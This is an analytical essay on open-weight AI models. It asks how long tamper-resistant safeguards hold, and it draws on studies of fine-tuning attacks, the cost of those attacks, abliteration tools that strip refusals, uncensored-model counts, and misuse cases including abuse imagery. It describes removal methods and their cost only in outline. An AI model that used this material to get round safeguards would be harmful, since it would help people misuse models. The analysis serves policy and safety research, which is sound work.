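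O'Brien and colleagues don't give a price for this retraining. They report that the attacks took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 data-centre chips, or 34 chip-hours. Maiwald and colleagues take this as the total for all four attacks. On that reading, one full attack used close to 10 chip-hours, which would cost about $50 at $5 per chip-hour. An outside estimate of about $200 also circulates among people who work on biosecurity. If a single attack took the full 17 hours, it would cost $170 at the same rate, so the two estimates may differ only because they rest on different readings of one sentence. Either way, one person could do the computing in a day or less.

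At Maiwald and colleagues' rate, the hypothetical attacker against TAR with 500 steps would need about half an hour and $2.50. The gain from TAR to filtering is therefore large in relative terms but small in dollars. In principle, a safeguard could force an attacker to spend nearly as much as a new model would cost, but the 305 million tokens are only about 0.06% of the 550 billion on which the models trained.

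O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 training steps isn't many in absolute terms, since an attacker who can run 100 can almost certainly run more. They hope attackers will instead be limited by the difficulty of getting training material. The benchmark and data sets they used cost more than $200,000 to make, and they think collecting high-quality material for an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and need expert help. Genuinely dangerous material could be even harder to assemble.

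The best argument for filtering is probably that someone who can put together an expert collection of dangerous material already has much of the expertise the model was supposed to supply, so filtering may still stop the novices it is meant to stop. But nobody knows how good the material has to be. O'Brien and colleagues say the relationship between the effort spent on the material and the success of the attack is not well understood, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether obtaining data is a meaningful obstacle.

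The tests could overestimate or underestimate how long the safeguards hold. O'Brien and colleagues expect that stronger attacks than theirs exist, which would make the true recovery time shorter. But a model that can again answer multiple-choice questions may still be of little practical help, and these models were weak to begin with, because the researchers stopped training them once they got half the benchmark's questions right. Rosati and colleagues dispute that filtering causes the resistance, because the filtered model's advantage over the unfiltered one disappeared under some of their test conditions and reversed in one comparison. Their test ran for only 293 steps with three repetitions, so it casts doubt on filtering's role but doesn't refute it.

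Filtering also suits only some kinds of harm. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise knowledge, such as scientific facts that appear in few documents, and fails for general tendencies, such as toxic language or a willingness to go along with harmful requests. A model needs no rare facts to write a convincing scam message, so filtering would hardly help there. Casper and colleagues add that it remains an open question whether filtering can limit harmful abilities that are closely tied to useful ones, as attacking computer systems is to defending them.

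### Newer results and larger models

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents to remove medical knowledge, a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, did only as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. For whole-document filtering, the reduction was only about 30-fold. The 7,000-fold figure measures how poorly the model learned medicine from filtered data, not how much computing it takes to undo the filter, because someone undoing it would supply the missing medical text directly. Under retraining, the filtered models were ten times more robust than models treated with a leading unlearning method, but this is a modest gain because unlearning fails quickly.

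The models in these studies are all small. Popular open-weight models can have over 100 billion parameters, but nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much retraining a tamper-resistant model with more than 10 billion parameters can withstand. The closest evidence is discouraging. Casper and colleagues cite a finding that filtering was ineffective in OpenAI's gpt-oss, though they think success may depend on how a developer implements the filtering.

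Maiwald and colleagues provide the best evidence on how the computing needed to restore lost performance changes with model size. They trained protein models, which learn from amino acid sequences instead of text, and left out the proteins of viruses. They then measured how much computing it took to restore the lost performance. One exaFLOP is a billion billion arithmetic operations. The dollar figures in the first two rows use Maiwald and colleagues' conversion for the largest model.

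| Parameters | Computing to restore performance | Cost at $4 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.29 to 0.44 exaFLOPs | $1 to $1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1 to 4.6 exaFLOPs | $14 to $15 |
| 3 billion | 14 to 24 exaFLOPs | $47 to $79 |

The computing needed for retraining rises with model size, roughly in proportion between the two larger models. Retraining did little damage elsewhere, worsening the 650-million-parameter model's performance on other proteins by less than a tenth of the gap it closed. The computing needed also depends on which ability is used to measure recovery. At 3 billion parameters, restoring the ability to predict the effects of mutations took 4.8 to 7.1 exaFLOPs, about a third of the computing in the table.

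If the compute needed kept rising in proportion to size, a model of 300 billion parameters would take 1,200 to 2,000 chip-hours and cost $4,700 to $7,900. That would deter some hobbyists, but 64 rented chips could finish the work in 19 to 31 hours. This estimate extrapolates a result about protein models by a factor of 100 and could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The trend is also disputed, since Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models need a larger share of their original training data to recover, but note that Rathi and Radford found the opposite in language models.

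Removing a safeguard takes about a day of computing or less in every case researchers have measured. For refusal training, the whole delay is probably about a week, if Llama 2 is a fair guide. For knowledge filtered out of the training data, the delay also includes the time needed to gather the missing material, which could be days if it's easy to find and many months if it isn't. No published study seems to have timed this.

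### The first person and everyone after

Tamper resistance could protect people by delaying the first skilled person who wants to remove the safeguard, and by requiring money and work from every user who wants it gone. Copying removes the second protection. If 1,000 fraudsters each had to spend $50 and two weeks of skilled work to get an uncensored model, many would give up, but once one of them has done it, the others can copy that model.

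A safeguard could keep preventing harm if every user had to remove it themselves, because it would permanently deter those who can't or won't. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards. But users don't need that skill if they can copy a model whose safeguards someone else has removed, so only a lack of incentive holds them back.

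The first copy without the safeguard tends to appear sooner when more skilled people are trying to make one. Suppose 50 people are able and willing to remove the safeguard and share the result. If each works independently and is equally likely to finish on any day, with an average wait of a year, the average wait for the first of them is a year divided by 50, or about a week. With only two such people, it would be six months.

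Raising the price of removal can therefore lengthen the delay even though the computing takes hardly any longer. Plenty of people would spend $50 to give strangers an uncensored model, but few would spend $50,000. Having to collect dangerous material may deter people in the same way, but only until someone publishes a collection, which others could presumably reuse against the next filtered model. Denuvo held for so long between 2020 and 2025 partly because only one or two people were cracking it. A determined, well-funded group could still remove an expensive safeguard and sell or leak the result, and more people will be able to afford removal as computing costs fall.

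## Uncensored language models: when in a model's life use and misuse occur

A safeguard that lasts only a few weeks after a language model's release would be worth having if most misuse happened in those weeks. Nobody seems to have measured when in a model's life misuse occurs. The closest evidence comes from studies of ordinary use, counts of uncensored models and of the programs people build on them, and a few well-known cases of misuse.

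### Use in science

Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, tracked 62 language models through 108,514 papers that cite them. An AI classifier separated passing mentions from cases where researchers had used the model to produce their results, and found such use in 22,504 papers. Trišović then divided each model's yearly count of these papers by the count in its best year and fitted a parabola to the results. The time to peak is the model's age when this curve is highest, and the lifespan is how long the curve stays above half its highest value.

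For 57 of the 62 models, use rose, peaked and then fell. Use peaked 4.0 years after release for models from 2019 and 1.5 years after for models from 2023. With each later release year, the time to peak was 27% shorter and the lifespan 23% shorter. Whether the weights were open made little difference.

These curves give a rough idea of what a delay would be worth if misuse followed the same path. Suppose that use starts from zero at release, peaks at age $p$ and returns to zero at age $2p$, along a parabola. Trišović's fitted curves have roughly this shape. The share of all use that falls in the first $D$ years is then

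$$3x^2 - 2x^3, \quad x = \frac{D}{2p}$$

The last column of the table applies this to a three-month delay.

| Release year | Age at peak use | Release year plus age at peak | Share of use in the first three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 4.0 years | 2023.0 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 3.4 years | 2023.4 | 0.4% |
| 2021 | 2.9 years | 2023.9 | 0.5% |
| 2022 | 2.0 years | 2024.0 | 1.1% |
| 2023 | 1.5 years | 2024.5 | 2.0% |

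Because recent models have shorter lives, a three-month delay would cover about seven times as large a share of scientific use for a 2023 model as for a 2019 one, but that share is still only 2%. A one-year delay would cover about 26% of a 2023 model's use. So scientific use is back-loaded, at least on a scale of months.

The third column casts some doubt on whether models simply age faster now, because all five peaks fall between the start of 2023 and the middle of 2024. Models from five different years seem to have lost their users at about the same time, presumably because scientists moved to the much better models released in that period. If so, this one wave of replacement explains part of the apparent shortening. Extending the trend would put the peak for 2026 models at about seven months after release, but I wouldn't trust that figure, since Trišović's data don't identify what caused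 the shortening.

The 2023 figure is also based on the least data. The counts are yearly and stop at the end of 2025, so each 2023 model has at most three data points, and a parabola can pass exactly through any three points. However, Trišović found that the trend still held without the youngest models.

Citations are a slow and partial record of use. A paper appears months after the work it describes, so use must peak earlier than the citation curves suggest. If use lasted two years and peaked after one, about 4% of it would fall in the first three months. Citations also miss researchers who use a familiar model without citing it, which makes the lives of older models look shorter than they are. They don't capture fraud either, because people who use a model for fraud don't publish papers about it.

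### Fine-tuned copies and downloads

Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, measured something closer to uncensoring. Hugging Face is the main website for sharing open-weight models, and they counted the fine-tuned copies that people uploaded there in each month after a base model's release. They then fitted an equation that other researchers had developed for the way scientific papers gather citations. The total number of fine-tuned copies after $t$ months is

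$$c(t) = e^{\lambda\,\Phi\left(\frac{\ln t - \mu}{\sigma}\right)} - 1$$

$\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve. The parameter $\mu$ sets how soon the rise occurs, $\sigma$ sets how long it takes, and $\lambda$ sets the final total. The equation assumes that interest in every model eventually fades.

The curves varied widely. Some base models attracted most of their copies early and others gathered them steadily, while some of IBM's drew almost no interest at first and much more after several months. The equation failed to fit ten of the 50 most fine-tuned models, including Llama 3.1 8B, because their growth was too irregular. It also forecast poorly. From 20 days of data, Bhandari and colleagues expected DeepSeek-R1 to reach 1.3 billion downloads within 75 days, but *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) put its total at 24.8 million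 in May 2026, more than a year after its release.

In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper interprets the same research as showing steady exponential growth in use. That fairly describes open-weight models as a group, but the curves for individual models vary too much to support it for each one. The number of copies is also a poor guide to how many people use them, since one copy may have a million users and another none. Bhandari and colleagues also can't count copies that people keep private or label badly.

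Download counts follow individual models more closely. Lambert and Brand's running totals show that people downloaded a small DeepSeek model that reads text in images 4.3 million times in its first month, 5.1 million in its second, 3.4 million in its third, and about 2.9 million a month for the next three. Downloads of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B rose from 2.4 million in the first month to 3.9 million in the second. Neither pattern looks much like that of game sales, which are concentrated in the first weeks.

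Older models also stay popular. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, and its 8-billion-parameter chat version had 152.4 million downloads by May 2026, more than any other model of similar size. But downloads are a noisy measure of use, because automated software fetches the same files repeatedly and a company that downloads a model once may run it for thousands of customers.

Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, found that outdated automatic software accounts for the surprisingly high downloads of models from before 2023. They therefore excluded downloads made more than a year after a model's creation. This is sensible for ranking current models, but it removes the years of data that would show whether use has a long tail.

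Data from OpenRouter, a service that gives people access to many models hosted by other companies, show much faster turnover. Lambert and Brand report that Meta's share of open-model use there fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August. The data cover only the ten most used open models each month, so zero means no Meta model was among them. Over roughly the same period, Meta's models still accounted for about a tenth of new fine-tuned copies on Hugging Face, even though Meta released few new models.

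The difference probably comes from how much work it takes to switch. An OpenRouter customer can change models by editing a setting, whereas someone who has adapted a model and built a program around it has to redo much of that work. People who run uncensored models on their own machines are more like the second group, so their habits probably change slowly.

### Counting uncensored models

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey by an AI security company, covers Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026. It identifies 3,471 original uncensored models from at least 1,055 makers, most of whom published only one. Other people made 8,164 compressed copies of these originals, an average of 2.4 per original. Compression shrinks a model so that it can run on an ordinary computer.

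Makers of uncensored models can use "abliteration" instead of retraining. This technique finds the pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals and suppresses it. A free tool called Heretic, released in late 2025, reduced abliteration to a single command. Makers published about 89 original uncensored models a month before Heretic appeared and about 338 a month afterwards. One account used Heretic on 72 families of base models in 79 days.

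Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, counted 11,598 uncensored models, over three times as many as 10a Labs, although their data end eight months earlier. Most of the difference comes from definitions. Without the 8,647 compressed models, their total is 2,951, fairly close to 10a Labs' number of originals. They also counted models that never had safeguards, such as the basic version of Mistral 7B, which had nearly 20 million downloads. Safeguards that only delay removal do not affect such models.

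Both counts have weaknesses. 10a Labs sorted the models with a single pass by GPT-5 and didn't check the results by hand. Lin and colleagues inferred whether a model was uncensored from its description and its links to other models and training data. They then tested 84 of the models they identified and confirmed that all were uncensored. On average, the uncensored models they tested complied with 69% of harmful requests, compared with 23% for models that still had their safeguards.

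The number of uncensored models is a poor measure of misuse, because many may have hardly any users. 10a Labs therefore also searched GitHub, where programmers share code, and found 1,643 applications that use or recommend uncensored models. GPT-5 classed 411 of these, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, a category that covers tools for hacking, fraud and writing malware, as well as content that exploits the lack of safeguards. The other 75% could have legitimate or harmful uses. Dolphin, a family of uncensored models from one prolific developer, powers 30% of the applications.

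The 25% depends heavily on how malicious use is defined. Lin and colleagues found 229 such applications on GitHub, and two security professionals who examined them judged only 14, or 6%, to be built for malicious services. Eleven of the 14 offered role-play, including a chatbot that imitates Hitler, and the other three offered storytelling. Lin and colleagues label all 14 "not safe for work". The GitHub projects are also mostly small. The 1,643 in 10a Labs' survey have about 11,600 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks) in total, or about seven each. The existence of a new malicious application is evidence that somebody wanted to build one, but people may not have been harmed by it.

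### Why the copies last

Models do not wear out. A copy from 2023 works exactly as it did then, and compressed copies are easy to store and run. People therefore stop using an old model only when they lose interest in it or find something better.

Removing an original uncensored model has little effect on its copies. The 192 originals from one maker, huihui-ai, had about 1,800 compressed copies under other accounts. Hugging Face removed the account of Triangle104, which had published 936 compressed copies, but 10a Labs reports that copies of them persist elsewhere. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the uncensored models they identified on Hugging Face were also available on at least one of five other sites. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers also can't make sure that users of open-weight models adopt updates, so a better safeguard in the next version does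 not change copies of the old one.

Hosting sites might do better to focus on the people who repackage models. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies in 10a Labs' survey, and most people who build applications have little use for an uncompressed model. Acting against those accounts could slow the spread of new models, but others could presumably take over the work, which is partly automated.

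Some services were still offering quite old models in 2025. Lin and colleagues identified 52 websites, most of them for sexual role-play, that ran on uncensored models. The most common model, available on 18 of the sites, was MythoMax-L2-13b, a descendant of Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023. It had been in use for about two years, much longer than any delay that current safeguards could provide. The count of 18 sites may overstate the model's importance, since most of the sites offered several models and some users surely chose a newer one.

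### Growth over the calendar and the age of a model

The number of new applications on GitHub that use uncensored models grew from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025, according to 10a Labs. This growth doesn't show that misuse comes late in a model's life, because it doesn't show how old the models were when developers used them. Even if developers had built every application on a model released the month before, the total could still have grown because there were more developers.

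The number of applications built on a particular model in a given month depends on how many people are building applications and on what share of them choose that model. In symbols, for a model released in month $r$,

$$n(T) = G(T)\,s(T - r)$$

where $G(T)$ is the total number of new applications in calendar month $T$ and $s$ is the model's share of them at its current age. 10a Labs measured $G$. The case for front-loading concerns how the product of the two changes as a model gets older, and it needs both.

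An increase from 30 to about 160 new applications a month over some 17 months is growth of about 10% a month, which doubles the monthly total every seven months. If a model's share of new applications halves every seven months, the two trends cancel out, and people build the same number of applications on it every month. A model can therefore seem to be falling rapidly out of use while misuse of it stays level. If misuse stayed level for five years, a three-month delay would avoid 5% of it. If the share fell more slowly, misuse would rise and the delay would avoid a smaller percentage.

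Growth also means that a delay removes the months when a model is used least. If the delay instead only postpones misuse, the misuse starts when there are more wrongdoers. At 10% growth a month, a three-month delay would mean about a third more of them when the safeguard fails. This wouldn't necessarily increase total harm, because the additional wrongdoers might otherwise have used another model.

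The number of new applications began to rise faster in mid-2025, several months before Heretic made uncensored models much more plentiful. 10a Labs links the rise to Ollama, a program that lets people download and run a model with one command. The documentation for 43% of the applications mentions Ollama. Ollama offers Dolphin by default, which probably explains much of Dolphin's popularity.

So application builders seem to prefer models that are easy to install over newer ones. Makers of uncensored models, by contrast, move to new base models fairly quickly. Models of Chinese origin rose from 1% of new uncensored models in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, as Alibaba's Qwen models became popular. A durable safeguard would mainly delay the makers, and builders who were happy with an older uncensored model might not notice the delay.

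### Reported cases of misuse

A few cases are documented well enough to measure the gap between a model's release and the first public report of its misuse. The last two rows of the table come from surveys instead, so their gaps are upper limits, and the misuse may have begun much earlier.

| Misuse | Model and release date | Reported | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| WormGPT, a chatbot sold to criminals | GPT-J, June 2021 | July 2023 | 25 months |
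| ChatBIT, a Chinese military research chatbot | An early 13-billion-parameter Llama, February or July 2023 | November 2024 | 15 to 20 months |
| LameHug, malware aimed at Ukrainian officials | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, November 2024 | July 2025 | 8 months |
| PromptLock, an academic ransomware prototype | gpt-oss-20b, August 2025 | August 2025 | 3 weeks |
| Muah.AI, a sexual role-play service | Dolphin 2.9, built on Llama 3, April 2024 | By mid-2025 | Up to 15 months |
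| BLACKHATGOD, a hacking chatbot | Dolphin 2.6, built on Mixtral, December 2023 | By March 2026 | Up to 27 months |

The non-profit group EleutherAI released GPT-J nine months before 2 March 2022, the date given by Lin and colleagues. Their date would reduce the gap in the WormGPT row to 16 months, but according to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), Hugging Face gives that date to every model created before it. The link between WormGPT and GPT-J is also mainly the seller's claim.

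PromptLock, the only case with a gap shorter than three months, was a research prototype, not a crime. The security company ESET announced in August 2025 that it had found ransomware that used gpt-oss to write its own attack code, and researchers at New York University then explained that it was theirs. The case shows that a competent team can put a new model to harmful use within weeks, but not whether gpt-oss gave wrongdoers anything they couldn't already get from rival models.

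A safeguard that held for three months would have failed before the public learned of any of the other cases, and for some of them it would have been irrelevant even if it had held. GPT-J had no refusal training to remove. The LameHug malware sent its requests to a copy of Qwen2.5-Coder on Hugging Face's servers and asked for ordinary commands that list files and collect information about a computer. A model is unlikely to refuse such requests, so the malware's makers did not need an uncensored version. ChatBIT's makers retrained Llama on military material, and Meta's main protection against that was a licence that forbade military use.

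The first four gaps get steadily shorter, from 25 months to three weeks. Wrongdoers are probably taking up new models somewhat faster, since far more people know how to use these models than in 2021. But recent models can only produce short gaps, because a model from August 2025 can't yet have a gap of 25 months. Old models also remain in use, as the BLACKHATGOD chatbot ran on one that was more than two years old.

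The table also leaves out most misuse, and the cases it includes are not a random sample. Security companies and journalists look for firsts, and a crime that uses a famous new model makes a better story than another scam written with an old one. This shortens the reported gaps. Investigators may also take months to discover what a criminal is doing, which lengthens them. A careful criminal who runs a model offline may never appear in any report, and most fraud victims cannot tell whether a model wrote the message that deceived them, or which one.

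Even exact dates for these cases would show only when someone first misused a model. If one early case were followed by years of heavy misuse, the gap would be short even though almost all the harm came later.

### The missing measurement

Testing the argument would require a count of misuse by months since the model's release, covering many models and at least several years. For each incident, someone would have to record which model the wrongdoer used and when. 10a Labs has the creation dates of its 1,643 applications and, for many of them, the name of the uncensored model. Where the model is known, comparing the application's creation date with the base model's release date would give a first estimate, although it would show when people build applications, not when they use them to hurt anyone.

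The analysis would have to correct for the age of the models in the sample. For example, if two models each produce one incident a month, and one has been out for 30 months and the other for six, their combined total is two incidents a month up to the age of six months and one a month after that. Misuse then appears to be concentrated early in a model's life, although neither model's rate has declined. Dividing the incidents at each age by the number of models that have reached that age corrects for this.

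It would also have to separate growth in the number of wrongdoers from changes in what they do with a particular model. A single model's age and calendar time advance together, so its record alone isn't enough to separate their effects. Comparing models of different ages in the same month would help, because the wrongdoers in that month would be choosing among all of them.

Finally, researchers would have to weight the incidents by harm, since one extortion gang may do more damage than a hundred people who use an uncensored model for lurid fiction. Gangs also have more reason to move to the strongest available model, so their misuse might be more concentrated early in a model's life than the role-play that keeps MythoMax in use. No published data seem to settle this.

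Until somebody makes this measurement, the best guess is that misuse of uncensored language models isn't concentrated in the first few weeks after release. The evidence is indirect, but most of it supports this guess. Scientific use peaks after a year or more, downloads of individual models hold up for at least six months, and websites still offer models that are two years old. OpenRouter's customers are the main exception, and even they took months to abandon Llama. A delay of a few weeks would therefore probably prevent no more than a few percent of a model's lifetime misuse, unless the people who do the most damage behave very differently from everyone else.

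## Stable Diffusion: abusive images in the years after release

Stable Diffusion, the first powerful open-weight image generator, turns a written description into a picture. The London company Stability AI released it in 2022 with partners that included the start-up Runway. Several organisations have counted abusive pictures, or the tools for making them, since soon after the release, so there are now nearly four years of figures. Nobody has counted the misuse of text models by the age of the model.

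### Three versions in three months

Stability AI gave Stable Diffusion to researchers on 10 August 2022, according to Tokenized HQ's *Are you looking for a timeline of all Stable Diffusion release dates?*. ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) puts the number of researchers at just over a thousand. On 22 August, the company let everyone download version 1.4, which ran on most recent home computers, according to Open Future's *Stable Diffusion text to image generator released under an open license* (2022). OpenAI's DALL-E 2 could do similar things, but only on OpenAI's servers and with OpenAI's filters.

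Cujobay's *Stable Diffusion AI Goes Public* (2022) mentions that the release included a classifier that screened out unwanted pictures and that users could adjust. But the classifier was a separate program that users could leave out. In *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, Stability AI also promised further tools to reduce harm, with partners it would name in the coming weeks, by which time it could no longer recall the weights. Version 1.4 therefore had no protection designed only to delay the removal of safeguards, and what such protection would have achieved can only be estimated.

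Runway published version 1.5 on 20 October, while Stability AI was still holding it back over safety concerns. A delay lasts only as long as everyone who has the weights agrees to it, which in this case was about two months. Stability AI released version 2.0 on 24 November.

No open-weight rival came close to Stable Diffusion in August 2022, so most of the harm that people did with open image generators in the first months probably would not have happened without this release. Nathan Lambert defends open-weight models and thinks many earlier fears about text models were overblown, but in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* he writes that image models are "well past the first red line", by which he means deepfakes of people who haven't consented.

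### Counts of child sexual abuse images

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse images online and has them removed, started recording AI-generated cases in May 2023, nine months after the release, so it has no figures for those nine months. It mainly counts reports. A report is usually a web page and can contain many images. The table covers only material realistic enough for British law to treat it as a photograph. It has gaps because the 2023 figure counts reports and the 2026 figure counts still images.

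| Period | Reports | Still images | Videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, from May | 42 | – | – |
| 2024 | 193 | about 7,050 | 13 |
| 2025 | 491 | 4,586 | 3,443 |
| January to June 2026 | – | 6,310 | – |

The harm has plainly grown, but how fast depends on the measure. In 2025 reports rose by 154%, while images and videos together rose by only 14%. Still images fell by about a third that year, then passed the 2025 total within six months. These figures come from the IWF's yearly pages for 2023, 2024 and 2025, its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, and Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026).

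The IWF attributes the 2025 figure to the release of several open-weight video models and says that people who had been making still images may have moved to video. If so, later models account for much of that figure. The counts don't identify the models used, so Stable Diffusion's share is unknown.

The counts also depend on where analysts look. Munoz Aroca (2023) describes a month-long IWF study of a single dark-web forum, in which analysts assessed 11,108 AI images and found that 2,978 broke British law. The annual figures leave out that study, which found far more material than 42 reports would suggest. The risk of undercounting also grows as the models improve, because the IWF records an image as AI-generated only if its source or metadata suggests so, and the most convincing ones may pass as photographs. AI images made up 1% of the abuse images the charity acted on in 2025, but the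 true share could be higher.

Children's reports are a separate, rougher measure. The IWF and the helpline Childline run a service through which children can have sexual images of themselves blocked. In the first half of 2026 it received 420 reports of pictures the children believed were faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) cautions that some of these may have been made with ordinary editing software.

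### Deepfakes of adults

For *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Oxford researchers Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt searched Hugging Face and Civitai, a site for sharing image models, for variants of image models that people had adapted to depict a particular real person. On Civitai they found 34,439 variants labelled "Celebrity", which users had downloaded 14.9 million times by the end of 2024. Of about 2,000 deepfake variants they studied more closely, 96% depicted women. Not all the targets were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

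Someone uploaded the first of these variants in November 2022, the month Civitai opened. In December 2024, users uploaded almost 2,400. If monthly uploads had risen steadily from zero at Stable Diffusion's release to 2,400 at the end of 2024, the total would have been about 33,600, close to the actual total. The actual rise was less smooth, with a jump in August 2024, when the German company Black Forest Labs released Flux, a better open-weight generator.

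The Oxford team also took a smaller sample of variants whose names identified the underlying model. In that sample, deepfake variants of Flux had 722,000 downloads on Civitai after less than five months, and those of Stable Diffusion had 759,000 after more than two years. This suggests that much of the recent harm would have happened with Flux even if Stable Diffusion had never existed, though Civitai and the skills that Flux users relied on had developed around Stable Diffusion.

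The researchers could count only the variants still online when they looked, so if Civitai or the uploaders had deleted many early ones, growth would look steeper than it was. Download counts also measure harm as poorly here as they do for text models. Only 14.5% of the variants had the tag "sexy", but uploaders had reason to hide their purpose because Civitai forbade suggestive pictures of real people.

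### A filtered model against an unfiltered one

Stability AI trained version 2.0 on images that had been filtered to remove adult content, Geek News Central (2022) reported. O'Brien and colleagues later tried the same kind of data filtering on text models. Emad Mostaque, the company's founder, answered complaints by saying that no critic could explain why a model should contain both adult content and pictures of children. He also said that users could put adult content back through further training, according to The Decoder, so he didn't expect the filter to stop a determined user.

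Many users didn't need to try, because they already had versions 1.4 and 1.5 on their computers. They were angry about the change, and two years later version 1.5 was still more popular than version 2.0. Hawkins and colleagues found that version 1.5 had over 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face around the start of 2025, compared with about 1.1 million for Flux. The second most popular Stable Diffusion model was SDXL, released in 2023, so version 2.0 ranked third at best. Automated software accounts for some downloads of old models, but probably not for such a large lead over version 2.0.

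The filter was not the only reason to stay with version 1.5. Fortune (2022) reported that version 2.0 also made it harder to imitate particular artists or depict celebrities, because of the way it interpreted requests rather than because of the filter. Someone who only wanted landscapes in a favourite painter's style could therefore prefer the older version. Stability AI changed several things at once, so nobody can tell how many people left because of each one.

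Even if the filter in version 2.0 had taken years to remove, it would have prevented little harm at first, because wrongdoers already had an unfiltered model of nearly the same quality. But the older model isn't a perfect substitute forever. Uploads jumped when Flux appeared, which suggests that better models attract more misuse. A safeguard on each new generation could therefore have kept wrongdoers on 2022 technology, but only if every developer of a good open-weight generator had taken part.

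In August 2024 Runway removed version 1.5 from its original page on Hugging Face. The 3 million monthly downloads that Hawkins and colleagues reported date from some months later, so people were getting the model from copies under other accounts. Uncensored text models have remained available after removal in the same way. Deleting the original may have broken some programs that fetched it automatically, but anyone who wanted the model could still get it.

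### What a delay in 2022 would have changed

Suppose that Stable Diffusion had come with a built-in safeguard against abusive images that lasted three months or one year. The safeguard would also have had to cover version 1.5. A three-month delay would have ended on 22 November 2022, the month Civitai opened and six months before the IWF began its count. If misuse had still happened on the same dates, such a delay would have prevented almost none of the recorded misuse.

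A one-year delay would have lasted until August 2023. Even if it had prevented all 42 of the IWF's 2023 reports of realistic images, that would be only 6% of the 726 such reports up to the end of 2025. The share rises to about 15% when counting images instead of reports and adding the realistic images from the forum study. Both percentages would be lower with the 2026 figures included.

Harm that begins only when the safeguard fails follows a different pattern, and the difference is large when harm is rising. The next table uses the steady rise in deepfake uploads over 28 months as a simple model. In two rows, something stops all uploads at the end of 2024, regardless of what happened earlier.

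| Assumption | Three-month delay | One-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| Uploads follow the calendar and stop at the end of 2024 | 1.1% avoided | 18% avoided |
| Uploads start when the safeguard fails and stop at the end of 2024 | 20% avoided | 67% avoided |
| Uploads start when the safeguard fails, and the stop comes equally late | 0% avoided | 0% avoided |

In the top row, the delay removes only the earliest months, when harm is lowest. In the middle row, growth starts later and has less time before the stop, so the delay removes the latest months, when harm is highest. When harm is rising and the stop date doesn't depend on the release date, a delay can therefore prevent far more harm than the calendar formula gives.

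Some of the growth around Stable Diffusion clearly began with its release. People wrote guides, built Civitai and learned how to adapt the model, and the IWF notes that some offenders' methods take months to master. But they could have practised by making ordinary pictures on a safeguarded model, so a safeguard against abusive images alone would have postponed only part of this learning. Other causes did not depend on when people began using Stable Diffusion. Hawkins and colleagues attribute much of the rise to Flux and to ways of adapting models with fewer resources.

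Some harm to individuals also depends on timing. A pupil whose classmates would have made fake pictures of her in the spring of 2023 might have left the school by the time the safeguard failed. The delay would then have spared her permanently, even if others later used the same tools on somebody else.

### Laws that were already coming and laws that waited for victims

Much of the relevant British law is older than Stable Diffusion. Courts treat realistic AI images of child abuse as photographs under a 1978 act, and a 2009 act covers drawings and computer graphics, so no delay was needed to make these images illegal. A delay could still have helped police and analysts, because they could have tested detection methods on ordinary AI pictures from a safeguarded model before offenders had the tool. There is no evidence that anyone would have used the time that way.

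The strongest argument for a delay comes from the sharing of sexual deepfakes of adults. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended an offence that would cover it in July 2022, a month before Stable Diffusion came out. Parliament passed the offence in the Online Safety Act of October 2023, and it took effect on 31 January 2024. Because the reform began before the release, its date probably didn't depend much on the model. The public had the generator for 17 months before the offence took effect. A three-month delay would have cut that to 14 months, and a one-year delay to five.

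But the law did less than assumed in the middle row of the table. It covered sharing a picture but not making one, as critics quoted by Hawkins and colleagues complained. Uploads of deepfake variants also kept rising after it took effect.

Other laws came in response to the harm. In mid-2023 the IWF argued that legislators could still get ahead of the technology. In February 2025, 30 months after the release, the British government announced an offence of making, possessing or supplying an image generator designed for child sexual abuse. The IWF's *Harm without limits* reported in March 2026 that Parliament was still considering the bill. By October, according to the Free Press Journal, adapting a model for this purpose was illegal. If offenders had been blocked until August 2023, the IWF would have had little to report before then, and the offence would presumably have come later.

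The United States took until May 2025 to pass a federal law, the Take It Down Act, against publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. As of March 2026 it had no federal law that expressly banned generators designed for child abuse images, though prosecutors could charge people who produced such images under existing laws. The European Union was then still negotiating its revised directive on child sexual abuse, and in October the IWF (2026) was still urging it to act. When lawmaking lags by three or four years, delaying the removal of safeguards by three months helps little, and delaying it by a year helps only if a legislature has already started work.

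## gpt-oss: a model judged against rivals already available

There is little sign that misuse of uncensored language models or Stable Diffusion is concentrated in the weeks after a release. A developer can still argue that it isn't responsible for most of the later misuse, because people could have used another model instead. On this view, an open-weight model adds danger only until an equally useful rival without working safeguards arrives, even if people keep using the original for years, so its safeguards need to last only until then.

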